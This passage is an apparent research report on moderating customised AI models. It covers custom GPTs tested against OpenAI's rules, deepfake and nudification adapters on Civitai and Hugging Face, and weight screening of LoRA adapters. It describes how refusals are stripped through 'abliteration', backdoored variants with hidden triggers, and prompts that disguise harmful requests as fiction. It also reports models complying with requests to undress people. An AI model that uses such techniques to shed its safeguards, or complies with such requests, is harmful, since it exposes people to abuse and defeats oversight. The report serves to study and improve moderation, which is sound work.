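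Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, found a similar limit with a different method. Rane trained two adapters on each of 18 datasets and summarised each adapter by the size and distribution of its weight changes. A classifier that had seen one adapter from each dataset always identified which dataset the other was trained on. For datasets it had never seen, it identified the subject, such as medicine or programming, only 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. So a provider might recognise retraining on a known bad dataset, at least if the training recipe stayed the same. When Rane raised the adapters' rank from 16 to 64, the classifier labelled all five new adapters as medical, although only one was trained on medical data.

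Researchers have had more success tracing which model another was derived from. Kawamoto and colleagues identified the base model of all 168 adapters. Thakur and Khoury compare whole models after subtracting a pattern that even independently trained models share. In tests on small models, their score separated every descendant from every unrelated model, even after fine-tuning, pruning or compression to fewer bits. It also correctly treated a model trained from scratch to imitate another's answers as unrelated.

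*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also describes a way to tell which of two related models came first, using a third from the same family. Suppose a parent model has two children whose weight changes are equally large and at right angles. Measured from the parent, the directions to the children have a cosine of 0. Measured from one child, the directions to its parent and its sibling have a cosine of about 0.71, because both point back toward the parent. The model with the lower value is therefore probably the parent. Across 176 language models, this test got the order right 95.3% of the time.

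The test works because separately trained children usually change in different directions, but this also makes it hard to match one harmful child to another. Ancestry is also a poor guide to behaviour, because harmless variants have the same parent as harmful ones, and a provider already knows the base model of every variant it trains. Tracing would be more useful if the provider found that one variant was harmful and wanted to find others built from it.

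It might also find a banned adapter that someone had blended with others. Kawamoto and colleagues could always tell whether a mixture contained a particular adapter, as long as nothing similar had taken its place. When they substituted a separately trained adapter for the same base and task, their best method detected only 52% of the real cases at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%. This weakness is serious for proving theft but matters less for safety, because a second adapter trained for the same harmful task should probably be blocked too.

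Comparing what adapters do may work better than comparing their weights. In Rane's test, accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose to 61% using the models' internal activity and 64% using their written answers. But the provider would then have to run every variant, losing much of the speed that makes hash matching attractive.

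## What OpenAI's GPT Store let through

Behavioural testing means giving a variant prompts and judging its answers. Researchers outside OpenAI have tried it on hundreds of chatbots in the GPT Store, a public catalogue inside ChatGPT. These chatbots, called custom GPTs, are versions of ChatGPT that users have set up for a particular purpose, such as tutoring or planning a hike.

Every custom GPT runs on one of OpenAI's base models, with its weights unchanged. The builder writes instructions in ordinary language, and ChatGPT puts them at the start of every conversation with that GPT. The builder can also upload files for the GPT to consult and give it tools, such as web search or a link to an outside service. OpenAI can therefore read most of what makes one GPT different from another. Outsiders cannot see the instructions or files, so they have to judge a GPT by its answers.

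### OpenAI's checks

Users created more than 3 million GPTs in the two months before the store opened in January 2024, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*. The company promised automated and human review, and gave users a way to report GPTs. According to its current instructions, *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, a GPT "may be checked automatically" before its builder can share it widely. The instructions do not mention human reviewers, though OpenAI may still use them.

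A builder whose GPT fails the check can change it and try again, keep it private, or in some cases appeal. OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing* says the builder cannot edit or share the GPT during an appeal but may still be able to use it. The check therefore controls who else can use a GPT, so failing it matters little to a builder who wanted the GPT only for personal use.

Builders can also edit a GPT after publishing it, and OpenAI's instructions don't mention a second review after an edit. If edits aren't reviewed, a builder could publish a harmless GPT and then make it harmful, as "bait-and-switch" developers do with apps on Apple's App Store. The instructions give no count of rejections, removals or successful appeals.

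OpenAI is now closing the system. By 18 August 2026 it had stopped personal accounts from creating or publishing GPTs, as a forum user noted in *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026). Most Enterprise customers lost the ability to create them on 26 October. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date, with an extension to 11 February 2027 for some workspaces. These retirement dates are for Enterprise, and OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* says details for other plans may differ. The replacements are plugins, which combine instructions, files and connected apps. OpenAI reviews plugins too, and its *App submission guidelines* say it may remove an approved plugin if it later finds a violation.

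### Five prompts for each GPT

*Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) tested GPTs from the store against three of OpenAI's rules, which forbid academic dishonesty, compromising other people's privacy, and GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship".

The researchers chose five search words for each rule, such as "girlfriend", "homework" and "hacking", and a program collected 821 matching GPTs in under 25 minutes. They dropped 19 that had no description and 20 because of technical failures, which left 782.

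GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then wrote prompts for each GPT based on its title and description. Direct prompts were open requests for something that might break the rule, such as steps for building a tool to monitor someone without consent. Deceptive prompts hid the request in a story, such as a question about how a fictional character might impersonate a bank to collect passwords. The main study used only the five direct prompts for each GPT.

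Collecting the answers was the slowest part. OpenAI offers no programming interface for custom GPTs, so the researchers automated the ChatGPT website, which broke its terms of service. A paid account could send only 50 messages every three hours, so sending 3,910 prompts from one account would take almost ten days. Another study, *Do No Harm?* (2026), found 6,233 medical GPTs in the store but tested only 1,500, because testing them all would have taken more than a year. OpenAI, unlike outside researchers, could run as many tests as it was willing to pay for.

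### Checking the AI judge

GPT-4o also judged the answers. For each one, it received the prompt, the answer and an expanded version of the relevant rule with examples of what was allowed and forbidden. It returned a verdict and a short reason. If any of a GPT's five answers broke the rule, the researchers counted the GPT as non-compliant.

Three of the researchers independently labelled 30 answers, 15 to direct prompts and 15 to deceptive ones, to see whether people agreed about what counted as a violation. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.826 for direct prompts but only 0.126 for deceptive ones. The researchers therefore left deceptive prompts out of the main study. When trained people disagree this much about a set of cases, their labels can't show whether an AI judge is right about them.

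One researcher then labelled 40 answers to direct prompts without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge's F1 score was 0.975, where

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. A judge with a precision of 100% and a recall of 10% would have an F1 of 0.18, although the ordinary average of precision and recall is 0.55. The researchers calculated separate F1 scores for violating and compliant answers and took a weighted average of them.

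The judge's accuracy was also 0.975, so it disagreed with the human labeller on one of 40 answers. This is a good result, but the test was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate extends to about 13%.

Small error rates also add up when one bad answer is enough to fail a GPT. If the judge wrongly flagged 2.5% of acceptable answers, and its errors were independent, it would fail 12% of GPTs that had given five acceptable answers (1 − 0.975⁵). It probably did better on cybersecurity, where it failed only 7.4% of GPTs in total. The test of 40 answers cannot establish how well it did on the other two rules.

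### What the 58.7% measures

The judge found at least one violating answer from 459 of the 782 GPTs, or 58.7%. The rate depended almost entirely on the category.

| Category | Search words | GPTs with a violating answer |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic | girlfriend, boyfriend, romantic, relationship, sex | 98.0% |
| Academic | academic, homework, assignment, exam, research | about two-thirds |
| Cybersecurity | hacker, hacking, cybersecurity, code, coding | 7.4% |

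Some failures had little to do with a GPT's stated purpose. One of the most popular academic GPTs offered to search and summarise documents, but it also wrote a complete university essay on request. In cybersecurity, responses could depend on the prompt's wording. One GPT gave instructions for a monitoring tool when the prompt mentioned network administration, refused when the prompt specified that the target had not consented, and complied again when the prompt didn't mention consent.

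Rodriguez and colleagues picked these categories because OpenAI's rules address them, so the sample provides no evidence about recipe or travel GPTs. The overall figure for the three categories also depends on how many GPTs came from each. If 80% of the sample had been cybersecurity GPTs, with the rest split evenly between the other two categories, the same rates within each category would have given an overall figure of 22%.

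The figure also counts GPTs, not answers, and a GPT failed if even one of its five answers was a violation. The share of violating answers could therefore have been anywhere from 12% (one for each failing GPT) to 59% (all five). La Capital's *Un estudio detectó que más de la mitad de los ChatGPT personalizados* (2026), a newspaper report, opened with the claim that custom GPTs break the rules more than half the time, which the study did not find. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds* applied the 58.7% to custom GPTs in general.

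The expanded rules may have been stricter than OpenAI's own. OpenAI bars GPTs *dedicated* to romantic companionship, while the researchers' version also forbids romantic role-play, so a GPT that gives dating advice could fail by engaging in such role-play once. The 98% failure rate therefore does not mean that 98% of the romantic GPTs were companion bots, though many clearly did break the original rule, since a search for "girlfriend" brought up bots that offered to be one.

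Other choices could have made the figure too low. Each prompt was a single direct request, and a GPT that refuses it might comply after a long conversation or a cleverer approach. The researchers therefore regard their rates as a lower bound. That is reasonable for the GPTs they tested, since five prompts can miss violations, but the rates are not a lower bound for the whole store, which they did not sample.

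These results don't measure how prevalent harm is in real use. Every prompt came from a researcher's program and invited a violation, while most real users of a coding GPT presumably want help with code. Popular GPTs failed about as often as obscure ones, so weighting the results by number of chats might not change them much. But a figure comparable to Meta's prevalence metric would need a random sample of real conversations, which only OpenAI can draw, since builders cannot read their users' chats.

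A custom GPT can harm users who never make a forbidden request. The security company Huntress found one named "Plus 5.6" that posed as an official OpenAI model and led people to a page that spread malware, according to The News International's *Report reveals fake ChatGPT model hiding malware* (2026). Victims could reach the GPT through a sponsored Google result for "ChatGPT", and its address was genuine because it ran on OpenAI's site. The GPT may never have appeared in the store, because builders can also share GPTs by link.

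### Violations that came from the base model

The researchers also gave the same prompts to ordinary ChatGPT, without any builder's instructions. They managed to repeat 688 of the 782 sets of five. The table compares the results with those of GPT-4, one of the two base models they tested.

| | GPT-4 complied with the rule | GPT-4 violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT complied | 292 | 14 |
| Custom GPT violated it | 34 | 348 |

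The custom GPTs violated a rule in 382 of these sets, and GPT-4 also violated one in 348 (91%) of those 382. Overall, GPT-4 failed 52.6% of the sets and the custom GPTs failed 55.5%. The results for GPT-4o were almost identical.

Customisation still seems to have made things slightly worse. A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so some sets would have changed from pass to fail by chance, but chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 34 to 14 less than 1% of the time. The pass-or-fail label also doesn't measure differences in degree. Several romantic GPTs adopted the persona of a partner or linked to outside services that advertised similar chatbots, which the base models did not do.

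Removing a GPT does little good if ordinary ChatGPT will give the same answer. OpenAI would have to change the base model, and that one change could correct hundreds of GPTs. Reviewing each GPT separately would mean finding the same fault repeatedly and blaming builders for behaviour they had not caused and might be unable to prevent.

If ordinary ChatGPT fails more than half of these tests, either the base model falls short of OpenAI's rules or the researchers read the rules more strictly than OpenAI does. For essays, the second explanation seems at least as likely. The rule forbids dishonesty, and ChatGPT cannot determine whether a user will hand the essay in. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the final judgment depends on how OpenAI interprets its policies.

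A provider could use the overlap to save reviewers' time by testing the base model first and forwarding only the GPTs that failed where GPT-4 had passed. Reviewers would then examine 34 GPTs instead of 382, but they would miss companion bots that made one of GPT-4's own faults worse. The saving would probably be smaller for variants with changed weights, because fine-tuning can remove the base model's refusals.

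Test results go out of date when the base model changes. When OpenAI retires a model, it automatically moves the GPTs that used it to a similar current one. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available in some business customers' GPTs until 3 April 2026 and then withdrew it from ChatGPT entirely, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A GPT that passed with GPT-4o might fail with its successor, or the reverse, even if its builder changed nothing. The 58.7% figure therefore describes the store only at the time of testing. A provider that relied on behavioural tests would need to repeat them each time the base model changed.

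### Seven removals

The researchers emailed OpenAI evidence of the violations. Five days later, OpenAI replied with interest and directed them to a public form. They would have had to submit a separate form for each GPT, which they considered unfeasible. At five minutes a form, reporting all 459 GPTs would take about 38 hours.

Two weeks after this exchange, seven of the reported GPTs were gone from the store. They included bots that offered sexual guidance to teenagers, simulated a romantic partner, helped students cheat or assisted with malicious hacking. If the researchers reported all 459, the seven make up 1.5% of them. Google, by contrast, removed 93 of the 147 loan apps that researchers had flagged. The comparison is imperfect because it is easier to verify that an app requests a forbidden permission than that a GPT gives a forbidden answer. OpenAI may also have acted on more GPTs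 after the two weeks, and builders may have withdrawn some of the seven themselves.

Cost is a weak reason to wait for reports instead of testing GPTs. Using automation to write the prompts and judge the answers for all 782 GPTs cost $10.06, or about 1.3 cents each. Paying a person in the UK to spend five minutes on one GPT would cost at least $1.25. At the automated rate, testing the 3 million GPTs that existed in January 2024 would have cost about $39,000, plus the computing needed to generate their answers.

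## How Hugging Face and Civitai moderate model weights

Unlike the GPT Store, Hugging Face and Civitai let users upload weights they have trained or altered, and other people can download the files and run them on their own computers. Neither platform can disable a model once someone has downloaded it, whereas Google can disable a harmful app that is already on someone's phone.

### What the platforms host

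Hugging Face started in 2016 as a chatbot company and became the most widely used public site for sharing models. It also runs "Spaces", web pages where visitors can try a model without installing anything. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit for the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that the site hosted over 2.9 million models, nearly a million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026.

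*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) put the number of models at over 1.2 million about eighteen months earlier. The number has since grown by roughly 3,000 a day, or 22,000 a week, about an eighth of Apple's weekly submissions in 2025. At Apple's pace of seven minutes an item, some 60 reviewers could look at every new model. The real workload would be larger, because the growth figure ignores updates and models that have since disappeared. In seven minutes, a reviewer could read a model's page and try a few prompts, but not learn how the model behaves. In practice, Hugging Face seems to act mostly after someone complains.

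Civitai, which launched in November 2022, specialises in models that generate images. Many are LoRA adapters that teach a base model to draw a particular style, object or person. Creators add searchable tags and example pictures to their models, and users can tip creators in Buzz, a currency that costs $5 for 5,000 units.

Civitai does some screening before release. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making child sexual abuse material, and removing about five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed to produce photorealistic depictions of minors, which they took as a sign that platforms can enforce a rule when they try. They may be right, but they judged models by their names and descriptions, and anyone who made such a model would have a strong reason not to label it accurately.

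### A safe file can contain a harmful model

Platforms can check a model file for malicious code without learning anything about how the model behaves. Some file formats can carry code that runs when someone loads the model. The security company JFrog scanned Hugging Face for known exploits and flagged around 100 models, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. About half of them could hijack objects on a user's device, though other security researchers may have uploaded some of them as tests.

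Hugging Face offers a tool that converts risky formats to Safetensors, which stores the weights without executable code. HiddenLayer's *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform* (2024) reported a weakness in the tool. Datasets can be dangerous too. Gil's *Hugging Face* (2026) describes an attack that Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026, in which a malicious dataset let intruders run code on one of its servers.

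These checks protect the computer that loads the file. An adapter that produces nude pictures of a real person can pass all of them because it consists only of ordinary matrices of numbers, while a harmless model can fail if its creator saved it in a risky format. To judge how a model behaves, a platform has to run it, find a way to read its weights, or trust the uploader's description.

### Content and tool at once

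In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) argue that models are harder to moderate than posts because models contain content and also work as open-ended tools.

A model contains content because it can memorise parts of its training data and later reproduce them. A platform that hosts the model may therefore be storing copyrighted or illegal material in another form, and could be legally liable for it. But a model is also a tool that people can use for purposes its maker never planned. A hateful post may distress the people who read it, but a model can keep writing new ones for automated accounts to spread.

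One of their case studies is GPT-4chan. In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open language model on a dataset of more than 130 million posts from a section of the forum 4chan notorious for hateful content. A chatbot running on the model posted there more than 30,000 times. Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in their browsers. One student tested it on harmless tweets and got a racial slur and an antisemitic conspiracy theory within a few attempts.

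Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. Three days after the upload, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the browser version and one-click deployment. Staff later blocked all access. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and a researcher could indeed use this one to study or detect toxic language.

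Delangue's first offer treated the model as a tool, keeping the weights available to people with some technical skill while making casual misuse harder. The final decision treated it more like a hateful post on a social network. Neither response required much investigation, because Kilcher had announced in a popular video what the model was trained on and what it did. The same weights might have stayed up much longer under an unremarkable name.

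Gorwa and Veale identify four practices that platforms were developing:

- licences that forbid certain uses of a model
- restrictions on who can get a model and how, such as making users request access
- automated moderation, including safety filters that developers add to their models
- developing policies in the open

They consider many of the filters badly flawed, and they doubt that platforms can keep relying on licences. Hugging Face's removal of several models that imitated the singing voice of China's president, Xi Jinping, suggests why. In one instance, a co-founder explained that making models for political purposes broke the terms of the separate software underlying the model, and that Hugging Face's own terms forbade impersonation without consent. But the site still hosted similar models of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*.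 Perhaps nobody had reported those. Whatever the reason, a licence breach depends on which software a creator used, so two equally harmful models can get different treatment.

### Nearly 35,000 models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute counted the downloadable variants made to produce deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of identifiable people. They first collected every model on Civitai tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, downloaded 14.9 million times in total. Four in five had a LoRA tag.

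Such adapters are easy to make. Many creators reported using as few as 20 pictures of a person, and one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card. Not all the people depicted were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Uploads were highly concentrated. Of the 2,804 users who had posted these models, about half had posted only one, while one user had posted 975. Banning the most active uploaders would therefore remove many models with little effort, as the researchers suggest. Money from the site was probably not the main motive for uploading, since all the models together had received about $1,500 in tips, or roughly four cents per model.

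The researchers then took variants of two popular image model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from both platforms. They left out rarely downloaded variants and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand, using their names and descriptions.

| Models of identifiable people | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Among Stable Diffusion variants | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Among Flux variants | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |
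| Both families | 197 of 5,158 (4%) | 1,884 of 10,191 (18%) |

About 96% of these models depicted women. The problem was also growing, and in December 2024, 44% of new Flux adapters on Civitai depicted real people.

The study shows such models were common and popular, but it does not show how people used them. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, and someone who downloads a model may make one picture or thousands. The researchers inferred sexual intent from tags and descriptions. The tag "sexy" appeared on 14.5% of the celebrity models and "nude" on only 0.2%, but creators had reason to avoid explicit labels, so these figures are probably poor estimates that could be too high or too low. People may also have used some of the models for satire or fan art. None of the model pages the researchers examined mentioned the subject's consent.

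Civitai's rules at the time prohibited showing real people in a "mature or suggestive context", but the restriction applied only to what visitors could see on the site, such as the example pictures. An uploader could post an adapter that produced pornography of a real woman, and the rule did not require moderators to remove it if the example pictures were modest.

Hugging Face had a stricter written rule than Civitai. Hawkins and colleagues quote its policy as forbidding content published without the consent of the people it represents, and conclude that nearly 200 models there probably broke it. Civitai was the more obvious place to publish image adapters, and its tags made models of celebrities easy to find, so the stricter rule may not explain the lower numbers on Hugging Face.

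### Civitai's ban and the copies on Hugging Face

In May 2025, Civitai banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the ban to pressure from payment processors. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, found that the site then deleted at least 50,000 models. This is reasonably consistent with the Oxford count of about 2,400 new celebrity models a month at the end of 2024.

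Civitai needs payment companies to sell Buzz, so those companies could force a change that Civitai's own policy had not produced. They only had to decide which business they were willing to serve, so they did not need to judge individual models. The resulting rule was easier to enforce than the old one because moderators no longer had to guess whether an adapter was meant for pornography. It was also much broader, and the deleted models included two of Vladimir Putin that people could have used to mock him.

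Civitai gave uploaders a short grace period before it deleted the models. Users had already begun to organise an archive, and they moved over 5,000 of the models, up to a tenth of the number deleted, to Hugging Face, some with batch-upload software. The new pages had names such as "Test model", and a separate website identified the files. Someone who looked only at the Hugging Face page would not learn that the adapter depicted a real person, and a search there for the person's name would not find it.

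The generic names prevented moderators from recognizing the copies by their descriptions, but the copies were still easy to identify. The Zurich researchers had a spreadsheet of the deleted models' names, old addresses and hashes, and a journalist used it to trace the copies through the archive's website. Hugging Face could have checked its uploads against the same hashes, at least until the archivists began altering the files. This would have required only cooperation between two companies or a request to two academics.

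Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions. It told Transformer, which published *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, that its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and invited people to report any they knew of. It did not say whether it was searching for these models itself. After the journalists sent links, it removed some models but left others up, and it did not ban the prolific uploaders.

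It is unclear how Hugging Face interpreted its own rule. Transformer considered the models clear violations because the policy forbids sexual content created without explicit consent. 404 Media thought the policy did not explicitly ban a model of a real person's likeness, since such a model produces sexual images only if someone asks for them. This is again the problem of whether to treat a model as content or as a tool. An adapter's file name or example pictures may show what it is for, as they did for many of the models that Transformer found, but an adapter called "Test model" has no informative name and no example pictures.

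A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found more adapters of the same kind, whose targets included sitting members of Congress and a senior judge. Hugging Face had removed some or all of the earlier uploaders' files, but most of their accounts still seemed to exist. These journalists' searches can't show what share of such models the company catches, but they do show that it left known sources of violations in place. Google, by contrast, counts strikes against a developer and eventually closes the account.

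Hugging Face had little legal reason to act quickly. As of June 2026, sharing sexual deepfakes was illegal in the United States and Britain, but no law in force in either country explicitly banned distributing a tool for making them. Britain had passed such a ban, but it had not yet taken effect.

### The AI Forensics audit

Spaces let people use an adapter without knowing how to run it. In July 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin published a three-part audit of Spaces, covering their safeguards, the abilities of the models behind them and the requests that users make.

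For the first part, the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories on 25 June. They had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the code of the nearly 500 that produce images or video. Only 3% showed any sign of checking the output before the user saw it, and none checked the user's text or uploaded picture. Most of the filters were the standard one that comes with Stable Diffusion, which returns an error if it detects an explicit image.

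This result covers only the code that each Space's author wrote, so a Space without a filter may still be safe if its underlying model refuses sexual requests or if it sends requests to an outside service that filters them. The audit gives no error rate for the language model that read the code. A few mistakes could noticeably change a figure as low as 3%, or about 15 Spaces, but they would hardly change the conclusion that most authors add no filter.

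The second part tested whether the underlying models refuse. The researchers identified the models behind the Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant for image editing. They gave each one an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a short, plain request to undress her. Seven of the nine models complied. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

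Nine models are too few to estimate a rate for the whole site, and the researchers did not choose them at random. But they are the ones a visitor would probably find first, so the result is worrying even if the other models are better. The two models that refused might have complied if the requests had been worded differently.

### What 1,081 requests can show

For the third part, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces and recorded what people asked for during one week. The Spaces produced no images and returned an error message to every user. The researchers stored only what people submitted, with no account or device details. After removing duplicates, they had 1,081 requests in 33 languages, which another AI model, Gemma 4, sorted into categories. The researchers checked some of its decisions by hand but gave no accuracy figure.

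Gemma classed 73% of the requests, or about 790, as sexual. Of these, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise someone in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. In 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 50, the target was a minor. Recognisable public figures appeared in only 3.6% of requests, so a filter that blocked celebrities' faces would miss nearly all of the sexual requests.

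These were real requests, unlike those in the tests of custom GPTs. The researchers call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual, but that claim seems too strong. A Space advertised that way would presumably attract a higher share, but many others do ordinary jobs and might attract a much lower one. People who want a background removed can use ChatGPT or Gemini, while people those services refuse have to look elsewhere.

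The error message could also have inflated the share of sexual requests. If 100 people wanted an ordinary edit and left after one failure, while 20 people each tried ten different wordings to get a sexual image, two-thirds of the distinct requests (200 of 300) would be sexual, although they came from only a sixth of the users. The researchers could not correct for this because they deliberately recorded nothing that could identify a user.

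They also could not tell how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people rather than AI-generated ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that many people use such Spaces to try to undress women, but weak evidence about what share of Hugging Face's traffic these attempts make up. Hugging Face could estimate that share by sampling requests across its own Spaces, as Meta samples views.

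### Hugging Face's reply and the inquiries

Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools use safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Both statements appeared in WIRED and became part of a US Senate inquiry. In a letter dated 30 July and published by Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan asked Delangue whether the company had ever tried either measure and what had prevented it.

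The company's argument has some merit. Each Space is a separate program, written by a different person, and some may pass requests to services that Hugging Face does not run, so a single filter might not fit them all. But the company could do much more than it does now without filtering every request. It could require popular image-editing Spaces to include a filter, or test them before ranking them at the top of a category.

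AI Forensics soon tried the second approach. A 5 August update to the project's web page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), describes a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce non-consensual intimate images. The group ran it on Hugging Face and found Spaces that could. An outsider can therefore automate the test, though the update gives no rates for misses or false alarms. Hugging Face would also have to repeat the test whenever a Space's code changed.

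Hassan also asked what review a Space went through before it became public, how many Spaces Hugging Face had identified as capable of making such images, and how many it had removed. The answers would include some of the kinds of figures that Apple and Meta already publish. They were due by 20 August, but neither Hassan nor Hugging Face appears to have published any.

European officials reacted just as quickly. France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). The Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to the Digital Services Act and the AI Act (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*).

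In June, the European Parliament had approved a ban on AI systems that undress people, due to apply from 2 December 2026 if the Council of the EU also adopted it. Stan presents the audit as evidence that the ban will miss its target, because the tools on Hugging Face need not be apps. But as Bouchaud and Semenzin describe it, the ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such images, even if they weren't designed to produce them. A working Space with no filter seems a plausible example. The ban less clearly covers an adapter file, which does nothing until combined with a base model.

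### Models that no longer refuse

The latest dispute concerns language models modified to remove their safety training. One common method, "abliteration", is based on a 2024 finding that a small part of a model's internal workings can determine whether it refuses a request. Removing that part makes the model much more willing to answer. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

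That is about 0.2% of the models on the site, and the labels make them easy to find. Deciding whether they break a rule is harder. Hugging Face bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. A model that never refuses may help with all of these, but it will also answer a novelist's question about poison or a security tester's question about a company's own network. The developer of one popular tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the tool simply "turns a model into an answering machine".

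The case for stricter rules rests on how capable the models have become. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open model, and found that it wrote working attacks on known browser weaknesses in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed. Determined criminals could remove those restrictions themselves, as the security expert Alan Woodward acknowledged, but a ready-made download also helps people who lack the skill or patience to do so. A sensible policy depends heavily on how many such people there are, which nobody in the dispute has measured.

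In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. The same uploader still offered another version without refusals, which users could download after accepting conditions. Other people's models with openly offensive descriptions also remained, and the company did not explain why it treated them differently.

Behavioural testing could confirm that a model complies with harmful requests, but every abliterated model would fail such a test, including those that people use for legitimate work. Hugging Face would first have to decide whether that ability alone justifies removal or whether the uploader must also have intended harm. If it judges intent by the description, an uploader can keep the same weights online by rewriting the page.

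## Screening adapter weights without running the model

Weight screening uses a program to read the numbers in an adapter and estimate what kind of training produced them. Unlike a behavioural test, it does not require running the model, and it does not rely on the model's Hugging Face page, which can be misleading. Four papers from 2026 report strong results with this approach, and two of them report tests with no errors. However, in all four, the researchers tested adapters they had made for the purpose.

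### Why running every variant is not enough

Cao and colleagues gave each of their variants 288 harmful requests. If each answer were 200 words long, testing a million variants this way would require generating 57.6 billion words. A large provider could afford that, but it would take time, and the provider would have to repeat the test whenever it retrained the variants.

The test could also miss rare behaviour. If one prompt in 10,000 produces a harmful response, a set of 288 random prompts will include one less than 3% of the time. An extreme case is a backdoored variant, which behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, a particular word or phrase that a reviewer has no reason to try.

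For some material, running the test may be a crime.

### British law on testing for child abuse images

In the UK, creating or possessing child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, is illegal, as the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains. A company that prompts a suspect image model to see whether it will produce such images could therefore commit an offence.

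Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) also makes it an offence to possess, supply or adapt anything made for creating such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The wording covers programs and electronic information, which presumably includes an adapter file. The offence does not target developers whose general-purpose models other people misuse. Only some parts of the Act took effect on 29 June 2026, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The official text, updated to that date, still marks this offence as not in force.

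The Act also lets the government permit chosen organisations to hold such models for testing. While the law was a bill, the press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the exemption would also cover tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. Someone without permission who handles such a model to prevent or investigate crime has a defence to the new offence, but would have to prove it in court.

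A company that hosts other people's files does not commit the new offence if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and removes the file promptly once it knows. Screening weights could put a host in an awkward position, because a high score gives it reason to suspect an adapter but not certainty, and without authorisation it may be unable to check lawfully by generating a picture.

### From an adapter to a score

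An adapter changes a matrix W in the base model by adding the product BA. A typical screening program works in four steps:

1. It forms the update BA for each matrix it examines.
2. It splits the update into components, a procedure called singular value decomposition:

   BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

A screening tool can use singular value decomposition to split an adapter's change to each weight matrix into components. Each component responds to one pattern in the input (v) and adds one pattern to the output (u), with a strength given by its singular value σ. An adapter of rank 16 has at most 16 components per matrix. The tool then measures how unevenly the strength is spread across them. Concentration is the largest component's share of the total, σ₁/(σ₁ + … + σᵣ), where σ₁ is the largest singular value. Spectral entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is each component's share. It is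 highest when all components are equally strong and falls as a few dominate. A classifier trained on labelled adapters turns these measurements into a score.

The two invented adapters below have the same total strength.

| | Adapter X | Adapter Y |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 8, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 3, 3, 2, 2 |
| Shares of the total | 0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Concentration | 0.80 | 0.30 |
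| Spectral entropy | 0.71 | 1.37 |

The highest possible entropy with four components is ln 4, or 1.39, so Y is close to the maximum. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of components, which is about 2.0 for X and 3.9 for Y.

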